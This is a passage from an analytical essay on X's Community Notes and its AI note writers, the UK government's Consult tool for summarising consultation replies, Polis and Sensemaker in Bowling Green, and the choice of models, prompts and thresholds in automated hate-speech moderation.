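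In the researchers' model, contributors submit a weighted average of their honest rating and the result they expect. The twenty who dislike note B might expect it to succeed, with a rating of 1.0. If they give that expectation a quarter of the weight, they will rate B 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.4, just enough to lift its score to the threshold. X would then show B as a note with support from both sides, even though none of the twenty had changed their minds.

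The evidence that this happened in practice is suggestive but not strong. The weaker link between viewpoint and rating could also mean that the rule encouraged people to rate more fairly, as its designers would hope. At about the same time, Twitter also relaxed its definition of a helpful note, Elon Musk bought the company, and notes began to appear under posts on the main site in November 2022. The researchers themselves call their comparison of controversial and uncontroversial topics descriptive. The rule also doesn't reward agreement with the majority as such. Note B, with a score of 0.3, would get neither status, so the eighty who backed it would gain nothing and the twenty who opposed it would lose nothing.

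The proposed alternative weights contributors by consistency. It first fits the model as X does now and measures how far each person's ratings stray from its predictions for that person. It then fits the model again, weighting each person by one divided by the variance of those errors. Someone who regularly disagrees with most raters keeps full influence, because the model's predictions already account for the disagreement.

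On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28% and the mean error by 5.7%. Better predictions don't show that it picks more accurate notes. The method would also give more weight to people who always rate along party lines, a weakness that arises because their ratings are very predictable.

### Faking agreement

Coordinated groups can also try to game the formula. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, used X's historical data to test whether such a group could make a note appear to have support from both sides. With fewer than ten ratings, the group could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. The test covered only the core formula, without the protections that X and Meta have built around it, so the live systems are probably harder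 to manipulate. The researchers have since added further defences to X's code.

They also found that a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's score. In an invented example, suppose everyone who rates a note is on the same side, half with a factor of 0.5 and half with a factor of 1, and the global intercept is again 0.3. If they all rate the note 0.6, its score is 0.3 and X withholds it. Now suppose the more extreme half lower their rating to 0.4. If the raters' factors stay fixed, the best fit is a note factor of −0.4, which places the note on the other side. The moderate half now seem to like it in spite of their views, so its score rises to 0.5 and X shows it, even though nobody from the other side has rated it.

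Cruder attempts to influence ratings are made in public. The Columbia Journalism Review describes how the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note on one of the owner's posts as unhelpful. The note had been rated helpful about three hours after the post, and it lost that status about a day later. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the change. The journal's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and another.

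### How AI writers earn the right to publish

In September 2025, X opened an interface that lets anyone run an AI system to propose notes. X supplies lists of posts that users have questioned, the AI writer submits draft notes, and human contributors rate them like any other note.

A new AI writer must first pass three checks on its latest 50 drafts. At least 95% of the drafts must contain working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%. The third check uses a model that X trained on earlier notes and ratings to predict whether people will find each draft relevant and free of opinion. At least 30% of the drafts must score higher than the weakest fifth of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth. None of these checks tests whether a note is true, which X leaves to the raters. When Miller and colleagues wrote, 65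 accounts had begun the process, of which 32 had published a note for rating and 19 were still active.

After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful ones, divided by all its notes. If 12 of an established writer's 100 notes become Helpful and two Not Helpful, its hit rate is 10% and it may publish 50 notes a day. If 22 become Helpful instead of 12, the hit rate doubles to 20% and the quota rises tenfold to 500. A separate limit stops a writer from making that jump overnight.

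A successful writer also gets more posts to choose from. The smallest list has about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000. A writer can use the largest list only if its Helpful notes have outnumbered its Not Helpful ones by at least 100 over the past 90 days. A writer that meets this threshold also gets access to ratings as they arrive.

X's engineers built the company's own AI writer, the Community Writer, to get as many notes as possible shown while using little of the raters' time. One model first picks posts on which a note is likely to succeed. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, then research the post and write drafts. One version, CN Grok, had extra training on what contributors found helpful. Other models reject drafts that look likely to fail. Once a note is out, the software checks its ratings every minute, grouped by the raters' side of the viewpoint scale,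 and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed.

Much like the Habermas Machine, the Community Writer thus aims to write what people will approve of. This could steer it away from accurate corrections that one side will reject, since each failed note lowers its quota. So far, AI writers as a whole have done better than people on divisive subjects. R Street Institute found that X showed 15.8% of AI-written notes about politics between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 5.7% of human-written ones. This may be because AI writers phrase things more neutrally or pick easier posts. Raters most often complained that the AI-written notes were unnecessary, giving this reason in about half of their Not Helpful ratings.

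### X as a contributor to its own system

Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, but used only 22% of the ratings. On 42% of the posts with a shown note, no human had proposed one.

These figures became public in the autumn, when X's engineers published their paper and the Community Writer's code. DiResta and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, then pointed out that X itself ran the six accounts that in September wrote more than 90% of AI notes and 55% of all the notes X showed. Twitter had created Community Notes so that users, not the company, would decide what counted as misleading. DiResta and Mantzarlis argue that X has ended up "reclaiming much of that power".

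Miller and colleagues reply, in effect, that the raters still hold the power. The Community Writer gets its posts through the public interface and is subject to the same checks and quota formula as any other AI writer. It runs separately from the company's internal systems, and X does not show its notes until human contributors have approved them.

The reply deals well with the fear that X could force a note onto a post. It deals less well with the worry about which notes get written, because raters can only accept or reject existing drafts. People can still write about any post, and on 30% of the posts with a shown note, only people had proposed one. But where the Community Writer supplies the only draft, X's choices of model, prompt and training determine what readers can be shown. Because raters judge each note separately, a modest slant in wording or in the choice of posts could get past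 them. Neither side presents evidence that such a slant exists.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage under the same rules. X's six accounts produced about 240,000 drafts in June to get some 3,600 notes rated Helpful, and DiResta and Mantzarlis doubt that an unpaid volunteer could afford this. Other posts on X are often the best source for a correction, and X's engineers can search them for free, while an outsider has to pay. DiResta, who runs an AI writer for election rumours, has found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait until a journalist reports what an official has already posted.

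A footnote in X's paper points to a further advantage for the company. X trained CN Grok on Community Notes data, but it forbids developers to use its interface or content to fine-tune a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model such as Grok. Outsiders can study how the Community Writer works but apparently may not copy its most specialised part.

X's accounts differ from other writers more in volume and speed than in quality, so quality alone does not explain their dominance. About 9% of their notes become Helpful when deleted notes are counted, a rate DiResta and Mantzarlis say is similar to that of other leading AI writers and worse than that of some of the most prolific people. By X's own measure, which leaves out notes with too few ratings to judge, the Community Writer does somewhat better than other AI writers.

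### What the open data did not reveal

Twitter announced in 2022 that the algorithm and all its data were public so that anyone could audit them, and X has largely kept that promise. Outsiders have rerun the formula, measured which topics go uncorrected and tested a different way of weighting contributors. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows the share of notes that AI writes. Few systems in this field allow so much checking by outsiders.

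R Street Institute examined more than 420,000 notes and 35 million ratings, but acknowledged that it could not determine from the public data who operated the AI accounts or which models they used. It still described the most productive AI writers as the work of small-scale operators, "often individuals", and argued against state-level AI rules on the grounds that such people would struggle to follow them. X's disclosure makes that description doubtful, at least for the largest accounts. Anyone could have recalculated the score of every note from those accounts without learning that X was writing the notes as well as the formula, which a public register of operators would have revealed.

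X has published the prompts for its writing models, but these do not show what CN Grok learned in its extra training. X's developer documentation limits submitting and managing notes to 250 requests a day, half the maximum quota in the engineers' paper. The June figures leave out Collaborative Notes, a feature that X launched in February 2026. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, when a contributor requests a note, an AI system now drafts one and other contributors suggest changes. The software then replaces the old version if it rates the new one as enough of an improvement.

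## AI summaries of public consultations

Before changing a policy, governments often hold a public consultation, in which anyone can comment on the proposal. The UK government runs about 600 a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors traditionally sort the responses into themes and count how often each theme comes up. Consult, a tool from a UK government unit called the Incubator for AI, does much of this sorting with a language model. Because Consult's developer and operator are both public bodies, public servants make most of the choices about it and have published many of those choices.

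### How Consult turns replies into themes

DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, described the process in May 2025. At that time, Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o without extra training, so the Incubator's engineers steered it entirely through prompts. The model first labels each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then lists the themes in each batch of replies, merges similar ones and rewords them in neutral language. Finally, it assigns each reply any themes that apply, giving a reason for each choice.

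Before that last step, the officials in charge of the policy edit the list. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes this in the tool's first trial on a live consultation, about the Scottish Government's plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four officials received the proposed themes, a longer list from before the final merging, and some sample replies. They could merge, split, add or rename themes, and an engineer made the changes. For example, the officials split a theme covering "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, because they knew what decisions the analysis had to inform. Respondents to the consultation took no part in the editing.

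Users can also set a target number of themes, according to *ThemeFinder*, the Incubator for AI's documentation of the underlying software. A target of ten instead of twenty forces the software to merge views that a longer list would keep separate.

### How well Consult matches human reviewers

The evaluators score Consult with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong themes and missed ones. Suppose a reviewer thinks a reply raises themes A and C, but Consult assigned only A. The theme it assigned was right, so its precision is 1, but it found only half the themes, so its recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 ÷ (1/precision + 1/recall), which here is 0.67. The evaluators average this over all the replies.

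In the Scottish trial, six officials checked Consult's choices. Its average F1 score was 0.76, and the officials changed nothing in 60% of replies. The evaluators concluded that the changes had a "negligible impact" on the ranking of themes, which they call the key driver of policy recommendations. But in the only question for which they print full counts, the top two themes swapped places. Consult found theme A in 318 replies and theme B in 277, while the officials found A in 250 and B in 329. Each theme moved by only one place, so the swap barely affects the evaluators' measure, but a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from Consult than from the officials. The evaluation identifies the themes only by letter, so outsiders can't tell which concerns swapped places.

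A larger trial used the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

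That comparison makes Consult look better than it should. Reviewers saw its answer before giving their own, so a reviewer who changed nothing gave it a perfect score, and the median review took 19 seconds. The reviewers' agreement with each other was also measured earlier in the trial, on the first 17,000 answers. Consult's score comes from the 70,738 answers reviewed after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes. A clearer list of themes would probably have helped reviewers agree with each other too.

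The evaluation's annex, which covers replies collected through a campaign website, shows how much scores can change between stages. The website asked questions such as what losing PIP, a disability benefit, would mean for people's lives. In the first stage, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second stage, Consult scored 0.86. The first stage is the fairer comparison because it used the same answers throughout. Consult did slightly worse than the human reviewers in that stage, although the margins of error overlap.

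DSIT also reports an earlier test in which two policy advisers each labelled 200 replies to each of three questions, apparently without seeing the AI's answers. Consult chose the same themes as the advisers' supervisor 62% of the time. The advisers matched the supervisor 70% to 73% of the time, but matched each other only 62% of the time. These results suggest that Consult performed close to the level of a human analyst, perhaps slightly below, when using a model that is now old.

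### Minority views and neutral wording

Good average agreement can hide the loss of uncommon views. In the Scottish trial, Consult and the officials could both mark a reply "Other" if it made a point that wasn't on the list. Consult did so 47 times and the officials 793 times. The officials added the label to 14% of replies. Some of these were mistakes, but when officials rechecked the replies, they often found that the AI's original long list had covered the point and that either the software's merging or their own editing had removed it. The officials partly blamed themselves and advised other departments to make fewer changes.

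They also used "Other" because they needed somewhere to put negative replies, which suggests that the neutral wording had a drawback. "This will ruin small clinics" might be filed under "impact on small businesses", a theme that could also include replies from people who expect small businesses to benefit. Consult labels agreement separately, so the opposition is still in the data, but a reader who sees only a ranking of themes would miss it.

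In the benefits trial, reviewers marked only 4.5% of answers "None of the above", which is good evidence that the list included the common themes but weaker evidence that it included rare ones. The ranking test left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. If 5,000 people answered, 240 of them could raise the same objection, and Consult could miss it in most of those answers without affecting the test. Reviewers added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, so in their judgment Consult missed themes more often than it assigned them wrongly. The Incubator found almost no difference in Consult's scores between people who reported a disability and those who did not, but it did not test other groups this way.

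Neither evaluation tested whether a different model or prompt would produce different themes from the same replies. Other work suggests these choices matter. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models*, based on work for London's councils, reports that AI chat tools assigned themes inconsistently from one query to the next and missed some responses. LOTI responded by building a tool with fixed settings, which makes results easier to repeat but doesn't show that the settings are right. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations texts with four methods. They found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods, so officials have to decide how to trade off speed, cost, depth and oversight.

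The UK Department for Transport has developed its own Consultation Analysis Tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research organisation. Running the same set of replies through both tools would be a fairly easy way to test directly how far the themes depend on the choice of software.

### Polis and Sensemaker in Bowling Green

Consult can count how many people raise a point, but not how many would agree with it, because respondents don't see each other's replies. In Polis, the software behind the Bowling Green conversation, residents submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software then groups people who vote alike. It tries several numbers of groups and keeps the division in which the groups are most distinct.

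The host of a Polis conversation usually writes some seed statements so the first visitors have something to vote on. In *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, an experienced host, nodescription, compares them to the chalk lines on a sports pitch because they show people what kind of contribution is welcome. The host also decides which submissions to reject. The Computational Democracy Project, which is responsible for Polis, advises hosts to reject duplicates and to split statements that contain two ideas. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* also lists factual claims that are hard to verify as grounds for rejection. Under that rule, a host might reject "the new road has made traffic worse" but would accept "I want less traffic."

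In Bowling Green, a local consultancy called Innovation Engine chose Polis. Polygraph, a design studio, then ran the results through Jigsaw's Sensemaker software, which uses Google's Gemini models.

| Choice | Consult | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | The department holding the consultation | The local organisers |
| Starting statements | None, as the AI drafts themes from the replies | Seed statements, author not named by Jigsaw |
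| Removals | Officials can merge or drop themes | Moderators not named by Jigsaw |
| Number of groups or themes | Officials, or a target set by the user | Polis for the voter groups, Sensemaker for the topics |
| Summary prompt | The Incubator for AI, which publishes it | Jigsaw, which publishes its code |

The two gaps in the table matter because seed statements and removals affected what nearly 8,000 people could vote on. Jigsaw's detailed guide to the project does not identify who chose the seed statements or who decided which statements to remove.

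Votes affect only part of Sensemaker's summaries. According to the software's documentation (Jigsaw, 2024), Gemini identifies topics and describes their themes from the text alone. The summary highlights the five subtopics with the most statements, regardless of how people voted on them. In Bowling Green, Polygraph listed 330 ideas under entertainment venues and 75 under visual arts. The difference may only mean that people can easily think of many different venues. If moderators reject duplicates, the counts are an even worse measure of how many people care about a topic.

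Votes determine which statements appear as common ground or differences of opinion. Sensemaker leaves out statements with fewer than 20 votes, so that a few people can't produce an apparent consensus. This probably excluded few ideas in Bowling Green, where ideas averaged more than 250 votes each. Sorting the statements into topics may have made more difference. Jigsaw found that repeated runs put statements in the same topics about 90% of the time. At that rate, a second run would have moved about 390 of the town's 3,940 ideas to different topics.

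In April 2026, Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, published a new analysis of the same votes (Warren County, 2026). The analysis used a "Consensus Index", which measures how evenly support is spread across the groups of voters. Like a bridging algorithm, the index could therefore classify an idea as polarising even if most voters supported it. The county also re-sorted the ideas into the categories of its planning documents, and says this required "qualitative interpretation".

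### The comparison with human analysts

Defenders of these tools can fairly point out that human analysts also disagree and make clerical mistakes. In the benefits trial, two reviewers chose identical themes for only 65% of answers, even though both had seen Consult's suggestion. DSIT found that the two advisers in its early test had skipped, misplaced or otherwise mishandled 29 of 1,200 responses.

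A team's disagreements can partly cancel out, but a single model with a single prompt tends to repeat the same mistake. In the Scottish question where the top themes swapped, theme A accounted for 84 of the officials' 148 removals and theme B for 70 of their 216 additions. Consult had consistently assigned theme A too often and theme B too rarely, and correcting this changed which came first. A consistent error is also easier to find and fix, as Makinson and colleagues observe, provided someone checks enough replies. The Scottish officials checked every reply, but said they would prefer not to have to do so in future.

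Another defence is that human analysts leave no record of their choices. Consult does leave a better record in some respects, since its code and prompts are public and it produces a reason for every theme it assigns. A human team also works from a written list of themes, but is unlikely to write down a reason for each reply. The human editing of themes is the least visible part of Consult's process. The Scottish officials edited the themes in group discussions over several rounds. Each round produced new documents, but the evaluation does not include the lists from before and after. Publishing those lists would let a campaign group see whether its objection had disappeared, and at which stage.

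A respondent who found such an omission could not appeal through Consult. DSIT reasons that the tool makes no decisions, so complaints should go to the department that ran the consultation.

### What governments did with the summaries

The Scottish consultation was meant to inform a bill on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. According to a DSIT press release, the Scottish Government announced the bill on 6 May 2025, before it had published its response to the consultation. The Department for Work and Pensions later used Consult for its full set of replies.

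Consult is still in limited use in 2026. The government's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), says demand exceeds capacity and a full rollout across government is planned for 2027. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the team is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations until then and cannot take new ones. The ThemeFinder documentation still advises against using the software for critical purposes.

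The results in Bowling Green are easier to trace. County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* reports that Warren County is moving "full steam ahead" with plans for its riverfront and is exploring an outdoor amphitheatre there. The county was already planning the riverfront work, so the votes mainly strengthened the case for it, but the amphitheatre idea came from the feedback.

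Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), presented to the county's governing body on 30 April, names nine priority initiatives. Volunteer groups reviewed the public's ideas and drew up recommendations, which Innovation Engine combined. The first three initiatives are to tell a consistent story about the area, attract new types of talent, and support start-ups. Residents' votes favoured help for start-ups. But the plan's short descriptions of the nine initiatives don't mention walkability, which the county's analysis describes as one of the clearest priorities in the dataset.

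The organisers' earlier choices may explain the difference. Before the public conversation began, they had set up eight volunteer groups, including groups for storytelling, tourism, talent development and economic development, so these subjects had advocates however residents voted. Walkability may still be considered, because the county's new analysis of the votes is meant to guide its next comprehensive plan, the basis for future decisions on zoning and public investment.

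## Automated hate-speech moderation and the choice of labels, prompts and thresholds

If Consult overlooks a theme, anyone with access to the original replies can still find it. Moderation mistakes do more immediate harm, because the system either deletes a post that the rules allow or leaves up an attack where its targets can see it. To build automated hate-speech filters, companies usually either train a classifier on posts that people have labelled hateful or acceptable, or put the written policy in a general language model's prompt and ask whether each post breaks it.

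### Where politics enters each design

Before a system can moderate hate speech, somebody has to define hate. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) defines it as communication that disparages people for protected characteristics such as race, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Under a definition like that, the post "Immigrants are ruining this town" can count as hate only if immigrants are on the list of protected groups. Whoever writes the list also decides whether it covers social class or political belief. The policy then has to separate attacks on immigrants from opinions about immigration, and this post could be read as either.

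In the first design, labellers apply the definition to thousands of posts. Suppose five of them read this one and two call it hateful. Under a majority vote, the classifier learns that the post is acceptable, as if nobody had objected. If two objections are enough, it learns that the post is hateful. The developer can also record the share who objected, 0.4, and train the classifier to predict such shares, so that the threshold determines which posts are treated as hateful. Majority voting disadvantages a small group most when its members object to the same posts and are outvoted every time. That is probably why Chen and Lee's simulated panels of five needed a much larger share of lesbian, gay and bisexual moderators than single reviewers did.

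The second design needs fewer labels, though the developer still wants some for testing. The prompt contains the definition, so its wording matters a great deal. "Remove attacks on immigrants" and "remove attacks on immigrants, but allow harsh criticism of immigration" could give opposite results for the example post. Even a detailed policy leaves gaps, and the model's training determines how it fills them. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites comparisons in which human labellers' biases followed their background and group membership, while language models' biases followed their training data and the aims of their fine-tuning. A platform that replaces labellers with a prompt therefore transfers some of their influence to the company that trained the model. If the system returns a score, someone still has to choose the threshold.

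The designs also differ in how fast a rule can change. A trained classifier keeps applying the old definition until someone relabels posts and retrains it. Editing a prompt changes the rule for every later decision, so a platform can fix a bad rule, or an executive can impose one, within minutes.

### How much labellers' backgrounds explain

Concern about labellers predates the current models. Fasching and Lelkes cite 2019 work by Sap and colleagues that found hate-speech systems may penalise the language of some groups, such as speakers of African American English, more than others. *Annotators with Attitudes*, a later paper by Sap and another team, linked labellers' beliefs and identities to what they labelled as toxic.

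Later work suggests that background explains only a small part of the disagreement. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle et al., 2025) cites Hu and Collier's finding that descriptions of who a person is often explain less than 10% of the variance in annotations on subjective tasks. A platform that balanced its labellers by race, gender and party would therefore still have to decide what to do when two similar people disagree.

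Reviewer training can also affect measured rates of rule-breaking content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates the share of Instagram content views that show adult nudity or sexual activity in breach of the rules. This share rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which altered how reviewers labelled the sample. If that is right, the increase does not reflect a change in what users posted.

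### The same sentences in seven systems

Fasching and Lelkes tested whether the choice of model matters by giving identical text to seven systems. These were Perspective, dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They used a template to build nearly 960,000 hateful sentences, such as "All [group] are [insult]", some with a call to act against the group. They used the same set of sentences for all 125 groups, so any difference in score between two groups had to come from the group's name. They also used about 380,000 positive and neutral sentences to test for false alarms.

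Mistral's moderation service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Perspective gave them 0.514. Scores for sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's service to 0.943 with Mistral's. The standard deviation across the seven systems exceeded 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores were closest for some of the worst slurs, so a platform's choice of supplier can matter more in milder cases.

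Across all systems, attacks based on sexual orientation and race received average scores of 0.822 and 0.786, compared with 0.557 for ideology and 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Whether that gap is a fault depends on the definition of hate speech, since a platform that protects only race, religion and similar characteristics would want lower scores for insults to activists.

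From the pattern of answers, Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. Mistral's service flags far more of these sentences despite its higher threshold, because it gives them such high scores. An operator who compared only the published or inferred thresholds would therefore wrongly conclude that Mistral's service is the more permissive of the two.

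The general models gave both a score and a yes-or-no verdict, and the score at which "no" turned into "yes" varied by group. For Mistral Large, this threshold was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people" and around 0.5 for Asians. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence that contained certain slurs, whatever score they had assigned.

The scores for positive sentences showed that the services treat different things as hate. Mistral's service gave praise of Ku Klux Klan members a hate-speech score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. When a sentence praised Black people but used a racial slur for them, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and OpenAI's from 0.018 to 0.142. A system that flags every slur will remove posts by people who use the word about themselves, and a system that relies mainly on sentiment can miss an insult phrased as a compliment.

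The averages exaggerate the practical difference somewhat, because the scores don't all measure the same thing. Some express confidence that a rule is broken, while Perspective's measures toxicity in general. The researchers also left out any definition of hate, to see how each model interprets it by default. The models might agree more if a platform supplied its own detailed policy. The test sentences were artificial and in English, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The study also lacks a human benchmark, although the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, says they are now comparing the results with people's perceptions of hate speech.

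Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) conclude in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* that differences between models are better understood through "censorship-as-deployed" than through safety alignment alone, which is only one stage of training. It therefore makes sense for outside testers to study the system that a platform actually runs.

### Giving the moderator a political persona

Civelli and colleagues kept the models fixed and changed the prompt. They gave six open models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, or personas, and had each model answer a 62-question political test as each persona. The test places answers on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme results and told the model to adopt them while it judged the same posts and memes.

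Personas barely changed overall accuracy in most of the models. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest, classified 78.0% of 10,000 statements correctly without a persona and an average of 78.3% with one. But it flagged 36.7% of the statements with left-libertarian personas and 31.5% with right-authoritarian ones, a difference of about 520 statements. With the left-libertarian personas, it caught more of the hateful statements but also raised more false alarms. The effects on accuracy largely cancelled out, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

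Personas with similar politics agreed more than those with different politics, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For Llama-3.1-70B, kappa on the general statements was 0.88 between personas with similar politics and 0.84 between those with different politics. On 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, the figures were 0.58 and 0.41, and the personas were divided on 96% of the posts.

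All of those Reddit posts carried a "hateful" label in the original dataset, so a perfect moderator would have flagged every one. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 61.2% of the attacks on left-wingers when given a left-wing persona and 41.4% when given a right-wing one. For attacks on right-wingers, it flagged 63.1% with the left-wing persona and 75.9% with the right-wing one. Qwen2.5-32B also flagged more of the attacks on its assigned side. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged more posts with left-wing personas, whichever side the posts attacked. The researchers suspect that larger models are more partisan when given a persona, but they tested three text models from two families, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of design.

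No sensible platform would tell its moderation model to behave like a political extremist. The experiment shows how far a prompt can shift a model, but it provides little evidence about the direction in which an ordinary moderation prompt biases one. An operator could still produce a weaker version of the effect by accident, for example by telling the model to judge posts as a typical member of the platform would.

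### When fewer errors look less fair

Even with an agreed definition and a fixed prompt, somebody has to set the threshold for removing posts, and the effect on fairness depends on how they measure it. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 posts that the rules permit, and a classifier wrongly removes some of them. The platform then raises the score required for removal.

| Score required | Group A, wrongly removed | Group B, wrongly removed | Total | Gap | Ratio, B to A |
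|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 40 | 80 | 120 | 40 | 2:1 |
| Higher | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 3:1 |

Wrongful removals fall by two-thirds, with 50 fewer for group B and 30 fewer for group A, so the gap between the groups halves. But a permitted post from group B is now three times as likely to be wrongly removed as one from group A, up from twice as likely. A platform can cite the smaller gap as progress, while a campaigner can use the higher ratio from the same table to claim that bias has grown.

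The ratio depends on whether it compares the posts removed or the posts that stay up. At the higher threshold, the share that stays up rises from 92% to 97% for group B and from 96% to 99% for group A, which brings the groups closer to equal. Wrongly removing 20 more of group A's posts at that threshold would satisfy every measure, but both groups would then lose 30 posts and nobody in group B would be better off.

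None of this includes the attacks that the classifier misses. If 100 abusive posts target group B, and the lower threshold catches 70 of them but the higher one only 45, raising the threshold restores 50 of the group's own posts but also exposes its members to 25 more attacks. Choosing a fairness measure means deciding how to weigh wrongful removals against missed attacks, which collecting more data can't settle.

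### How an announcement at Meta became an automated rule

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would loosen its rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and replace fact-checkers with user-written notes. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, he said governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship, much of it "clearly political". Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, argued that users should be able to say what people can say on television or in Congress.

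Meta changed its policy text the same day. It renamed its "hate speech" rules "hateful conduct" and deleted the statement that such speech creates intimidation and exclusion, along with every mention of offline violence (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). Under the new text, Meta allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate (Fortune, 2025). It kept its bans on slurs, Holocaust denial and Blackface.

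Public policies leave reviewers unsure how to apply them, so Meta adds unpublished guidelines. Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* describes these guidelines. Examples in training materials also determine how reviewers interpret a policy's general wording. According to the Latin Times, Meta's materials listed "Gay people are sinners" and "Mexican immigrants are trash!" among the posts that reviewers should now leave up.

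Meta also raised the thresholds of its automated systems, sometimes required several layers of review before a removal, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). For less severe violations, it relied more on users' reports. Removals fell across a range of policy areas, and Meta says that mistakes in the United States halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Because Meta changed its rules and thresholds together, the totals don't show how much each contributed to these declines.

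Meta also says that the prevalence of violating content stayed largely the same, with small increases in bullying and graphic violence on Facebook. This is somewhat reassuring about the thresholds, but not about the new rules, because posts that Meta now permits no longer count as violations. Users could see many more posts that the old rules banned without any rise in the reported prevalence of hateful conduct.

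Meta then moved more decisions to language models. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), it said that its staff would still write the policies, train and test the models, and make the hardest decisions. The models have to outperform existing methods in tests that compare their decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers. Meta stresses that the shift does not change the Community Standards, which would mean that the models enforce the 2025 rules.

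Meta's system combines the two designs. By 2025 the company was training language models on its Community Standards. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta has since moved from Google's Gemini to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. If those decisions date from after January 2025, every reviewer who followed the new guidelines and left up "Gay people are sinners" helped train the model to do the same, and it would keep doing so after those reviewers had gone.

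Language models may soon replace many of Meta's human reviewers. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times report, the models had taken over about half of human review requests by June 2026. For some kinds of content, the number of requests sent to people could fall by more than 90% by the end of the year. People usually still handle appeals.

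The test results that Meta (2026) published with the March announcement cover scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech. In those three areas, its systems caught twice as many violations as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. These results are weak evidence of how well the systems judge hate speech, because an impersonated celebrity can confirm that an account is fake, but nobody can settle in the same way whether a remark about immigrants is hateful.

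### Complaints from conservatives and from minorities

Conservatives complain that moderation silences them, and Meta's error rate gives the complaint some support. Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. FIRE, a US free-speech group, cited this estimate when it welcomed the policy change. But the estimate doesn't break the mistakes down by political side, and the unequal Twitter suspensions that Mosleh studied don't prove political bias either.

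In Fasching and Lelkes's comparison of seven systems, all six with printed figures for both groups gave the same attacks higher scores when the target was Christians than when it was "woke people". This fits poorly with the idea that models simply protect progressive groups. However, the scores are for attacks on each group, so they don't show whether the systems remove too many posts by Christians or conservatives.

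The rules themselves provide a better argument for the conservative complaint. A ban on calling homosexuality abnormal falls mostly on people with conservative religious views, even if the classifier never makes a mistake. Meta accepted a version of this argument when it cited political and religious discourse as its reason for allowing such statements. The change shifted the burden to the people those posts describe, so the rule is still not neutral.

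Some critics say that moderation fails minorities. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) quotes one who called Meta's new policy "a complete break with best practices in content moderation". Moderation systems have penalised African American English and harmless statements about being gay. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services remove both too many and too few posts about particular groups. Raising the score at which a post is removed would reduce wrongful removals but leave more hate speech up.

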